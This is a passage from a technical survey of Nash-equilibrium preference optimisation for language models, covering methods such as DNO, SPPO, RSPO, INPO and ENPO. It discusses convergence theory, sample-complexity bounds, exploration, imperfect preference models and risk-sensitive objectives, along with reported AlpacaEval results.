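Developers also keep a single policy, not the average. Rosset and colleagues consider it unrealistic to deploy the mixture and rely on a different property, that each exact update beats the policy before it:

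P(πₜ₊₁ ≻ πₜ) ≥ 1/2 + KL(πₜ₊₁‖πₜ)/η.

If the win rates contain errors of up to ε, the guaranteed improvement from an update drops by up to 2ε, so a small update based on biased win rates may produce a worse policy. One suggestion is to use validation data to choose the best policy from all rounds.

A sequence in which every policy beats the last need not approach an equilibrium. In the inflation example, the equilibrium mixture wins exactly half of its comparisons against any policy. Substituting it for π in the first formula shows that its divergence from the current policy changes by log Zₜ − η/2 each round, which is never negative. For the policy that answers A half the time and η = 1, log Z is 0.5004, so the exact update moves the policy slightly further from equilibrium. Successive policies circle the equilibrium at a growing distance, and only their average converges.

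A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy can make the last policy converge too. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) add such a penalty to SPPO's loss and prove convergence to the equilibrium of the penalised game, provided that the step size is no larger than the penalty's coefficient. They worry that a small preference model such as PairRM may judge poorly when the policy's text is unlike the reference policy's, and that training without a penalty then exploits its mistakes. With tuned penalties, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from SPPO's 28.5% to 35.4% for Mistral-7B, from 38.8% to 43.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 50.5% to 51.8% for Gemma-2B. The experiments follow SPPO's set-up, whose step size is far above any usual penalty coefficient, so the gains are evidence that the penalty helps in practice but do not support the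 theorem.

### What finite-sample theory counts

Rosset and colleagues analyse how well one round of DNO can fit the ideal update from a limited amount of data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E over x of [TV(πₜ₊₁, π*ₜ₊₁)²] ≤ O(C · R² · log(|Π|/δ) / N).

Here π*ₜ₊₁ is the exact update and πₜ₊₁ the policy that training finds. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. A distance of 0.05 can change a win rate against the policy by at most 0.05. The bound depends on four quantities:

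- N is the number of training pairs. The typical distance shrinks with √N.
- |Π| is the number of policies that the model could represent.
- R is the range of the rewards. For win rates it is 1, but scaling them up to make the targets steeper increases it.
- C measures coverage. It compares the model's squared errors on pairs from the new policies with its squared errors on the training pairs. If the ideal policy mostly gives responses that make up one in a thousand of the training samples, C can reach the hundreds.

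The bound is too loose to give a useful estimate of how many pairs a real model needs. For a model with eight billion 16-bit parameters, the log of the number of possible policies, log |Π|, is about 9 × 10¹⁰, while a round of SPPO uses about 20,000 prompts. Tsai and colleagues add that a neural network is not guaranteed to have a small C or to be able to represent the ideal update. They conclude that the guarantee does not cover the practical version, with its ratings, filters and single final checkpoint.

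The number of opponents per response does not appear in the bound because the theorem assumes exact win rates. Under a squared loss, it would enter through noise in the regression targets. Estimating each win rate from m binary verdicts adds noise with variance of at most 1/(4m) to each target, and pooling N independent targets reduces the variance to at most 1/(4mN). This limit depends only on the total number of comparisons, mN, so no single response needs an accurate win rate.

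*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) also counts recorded preferences in total. Its result applies to a game with a finite set of responses Y and a KL penalty with coefficient β. For ordinary win rates, the result implies that the equilibrium computed from n preferences has a KL divergence from the true equilibrium of at most about log(|Y|/δ)/(β²n). Weakening the penalty by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the number of preferences needed for the same bound by 100.

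### When the policy never writes the responses that matter

A good total is of little use if the comparisons leave out important responses. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which INPO, which samples only from its own policies, stays a constant distance from equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ for as long as

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4β)),

where n is the number of samples per round. For β = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this allows about 1.8 billion samples without progress. For β = 0.1 the condition never holds and the result is empty. It is also a worst case. In the researchers' own experiments β was 0.0025, for which the formula gives an astronomical number, yet three rounds of INPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 28.6% to 45.8%.

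Their alternative, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), trains a second policy to write responses about which the existing data leave the most uncertainty. Its total regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, and depends only polynomially on 1/β. The proof assumes a finite set of policies that contains the reference policy, the equilibrium and the exact update of every policy not already close to equilibrium. It also assumes that the log-ratio between any two of these policies is at most a constant divided by β. A variant reduces the regret to order log T, but it needs a solver for the whole game and a known set of candidate preference functions that includes the true one.

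Unlike the other results, ENPO's guarantee specifies how many opponents to use per response. In round t, the algorithm compares every response it has stored so far with t new responses from the current policy, because win rates against earlier policies are out of date. The growing number of opponents keeps the squared errors, summed over T rounds, to about (log T)/4 per response, but round 100 alone takes about a million comparisons. Nan and colleagues did not try to find the smallest number of opponents that would work, so the proof might also work with fewer.

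The version they trained takes much less compute, using two training responses and four opponents per prompt. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, averaged over three training runs.

| Step size η | INPO | Practical ENPO |
|---|---|---|
| 133 | 45.8% | 44.3% |
| 267 | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| 533 | 39.6% | 47.5% |
| 1,067 | 26.8% | 47.9% |

At the largest step size, INPO ended below the untrained model, while the exploratory method had its best result. The penalty β also changed in the last two rows. In addition, the exploratory method has a term that keeps each policy close to the previous one, so its stability may come more from that term than from exploration. At their best settings, the two methods differ by only 2.1 points.

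### An imperfect preference model as a different game

Exact convergence under a preference model P̂ gives an equilibrium π̂ of the game that P̂ defines. If every probability in P̂ is within ε of the true preference function, the exploitability of π̂ under the true preferences is at most ε. The proof takes one line. For any rival π,

P(π ≻ π̂) ≤ P̂(π ≻ π̂) + ε ≤ 1/2 + ε.

The largest error on any pair can overstate how exploitable the resulting policy is. In the earlier cycle with preferences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, thresholding changes two of the probabilities by 0.4, but the exploitability of the resulting equilibrium is only 0.1. Exploitability depends on the average error in a rival's comparisons with the responses that π̂ gives. A preference model can therefore do well on a benchmark of typical pairs and still leave the trained policy exploitable if its errors are concentrated on that policy's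 responses.

A policy can have low exploitability and still be far from the intended one. If people prefer A to B 51% of the time and the model's estimate is 49%, the equilibrium switches from always A to always B, which raises exploitability by only 0.01. A KL penalty makes the change gradual. With a reference policy that gives A and B equally often and a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the same error lowers the probability of A from 52.5% to 47.5%. With β = 0.01, it lowers it from 73% to 27%. Horwitz and colleagues prove a general version, which for ordinary win rates bounds the KL divergence between the two equilibria by (ε/β)², where ε is the largest difference between the two preference functions' win rates.

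The penalty has a price of its own, because it holds the policy back from improvements that the judge has identified correctly. Repeating the one-line proof for the penalised game gives

P(π ≻ π̂) ≤ 1/2 + ε + β · [KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π̂‖π_ref)].

Against a rival that uses only the best 1% of the reference policy's responses, the penalty term can reach 0.46 at β = 0.1 and 0.046 at β = 0.01. A trainer therefore has reason to lower β if the judge is accurate, but to accept a larger β if they distrust it.

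### Training against the worst plausible preferences

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, model the judge's error as part of the game. An adversary chooses both the rival policy and the preference function, but the preferences can move only a limited distance ρ from the estimated ones, measured by KL divergence summed over all pairs of responses. Turning a 54% preference into an even one adds 0.003 to this distance, and doing the same to a 75% preference adds 0.14. They seek the policy with the highest worst-case win rate. For a finite set of responses, they give an algorithm whose average policy approaches this optimum at a rate of 1/√T, up to an error that grows with ρ.

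Ahmed and colleagues tested the idea on 60 artificial games, each a cycle of three responses with one very slight preference and two strong ones. With a budget of 0.2, the ordinary equilibrium was 0.032 below the best achievable worst case, and robust training recovered 96% of the difference. By their definition, a budget of 0.2 can completely cancel a preference of 75%, although they describe the strong preferences as out of the adversary's reach. When the real error was small, with an adversary budget of only 0.05, the policy trained for a budget of 0.2 did worse on average than the ordinary equilibrium.

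In a test on summaries, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the robust method, using PairRM as the estimated preference function and three other language models as judges. They compared it with Nash-MD-PG, which treats PairRM's estimates as correct, under two training budgets. Across the six combinations of budget and judge, the robust model's win rate was between 58% and 73% in five and 49% in the sixth. These results are encouraging because the judges had no part in training. But the robust method also trains a separate opponent, while Nash-MD-PG uses a mixture of the current and reference policies, so the gain may not come from the adversarial preferences alone. The researchers state that their experiments do not verify the guarantees.

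### Penalising uneven win rates

Horwitz and colleagues train policies to maximize a risk measure instead of the average probability of winning. One such measure is a response's average probability of winning against the quarter of opponents it does worst against. The aim is to avoid policies that do well on average but fail badly in some cases. The earlier response that wins with probability 0.9 or 0.3 has a win rate of 0.6 but a worst-quarter score of 0.3, so it would rank below a response that beats every opponent with probability 0.55.

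This change makes the number of opponents per response important again. A small sample estimates an ordinary win rate without bias because the win rate is an average, but small-sample estimates of a risk measure are generally biased. With four opponents, the worst quarter is the single worst result, which for this response averages 0.34 instead of 0.30. Horwitz and colleagues show that the bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/m for m opponents, and that further rounds do not remove it. They correct for it by estimating the bias from the same samples and subtracting it. In a simulation, this cut the squared error about fiftyfold with 15 samples but made little difference with 150 or more. Sampled binary labels would not work for such a target, because the worst quarter of the verdicts would be all losses for any response that loses at least a quarter of the time.

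The experiments used a dataset of questions with safety labels and counted a win only if a response was both preferred and safer. On the worst eighth of randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-sensitive model won 37% of comparisons and the corresponding ordinary model won 27%. The test had only 100 prompts, so the worst eighth was about a dozen. Both figures had standard deviations of around 10 points. On the worst quarter, averaged over four sets of prompts, the five risk-sensitive models improved on the ordinary one by between 0.2 and 5.0 points. The ordinary model also seems to have been trained with one opponent per response, while a risk measure needs several, so some of the improvement may come from better estimates.
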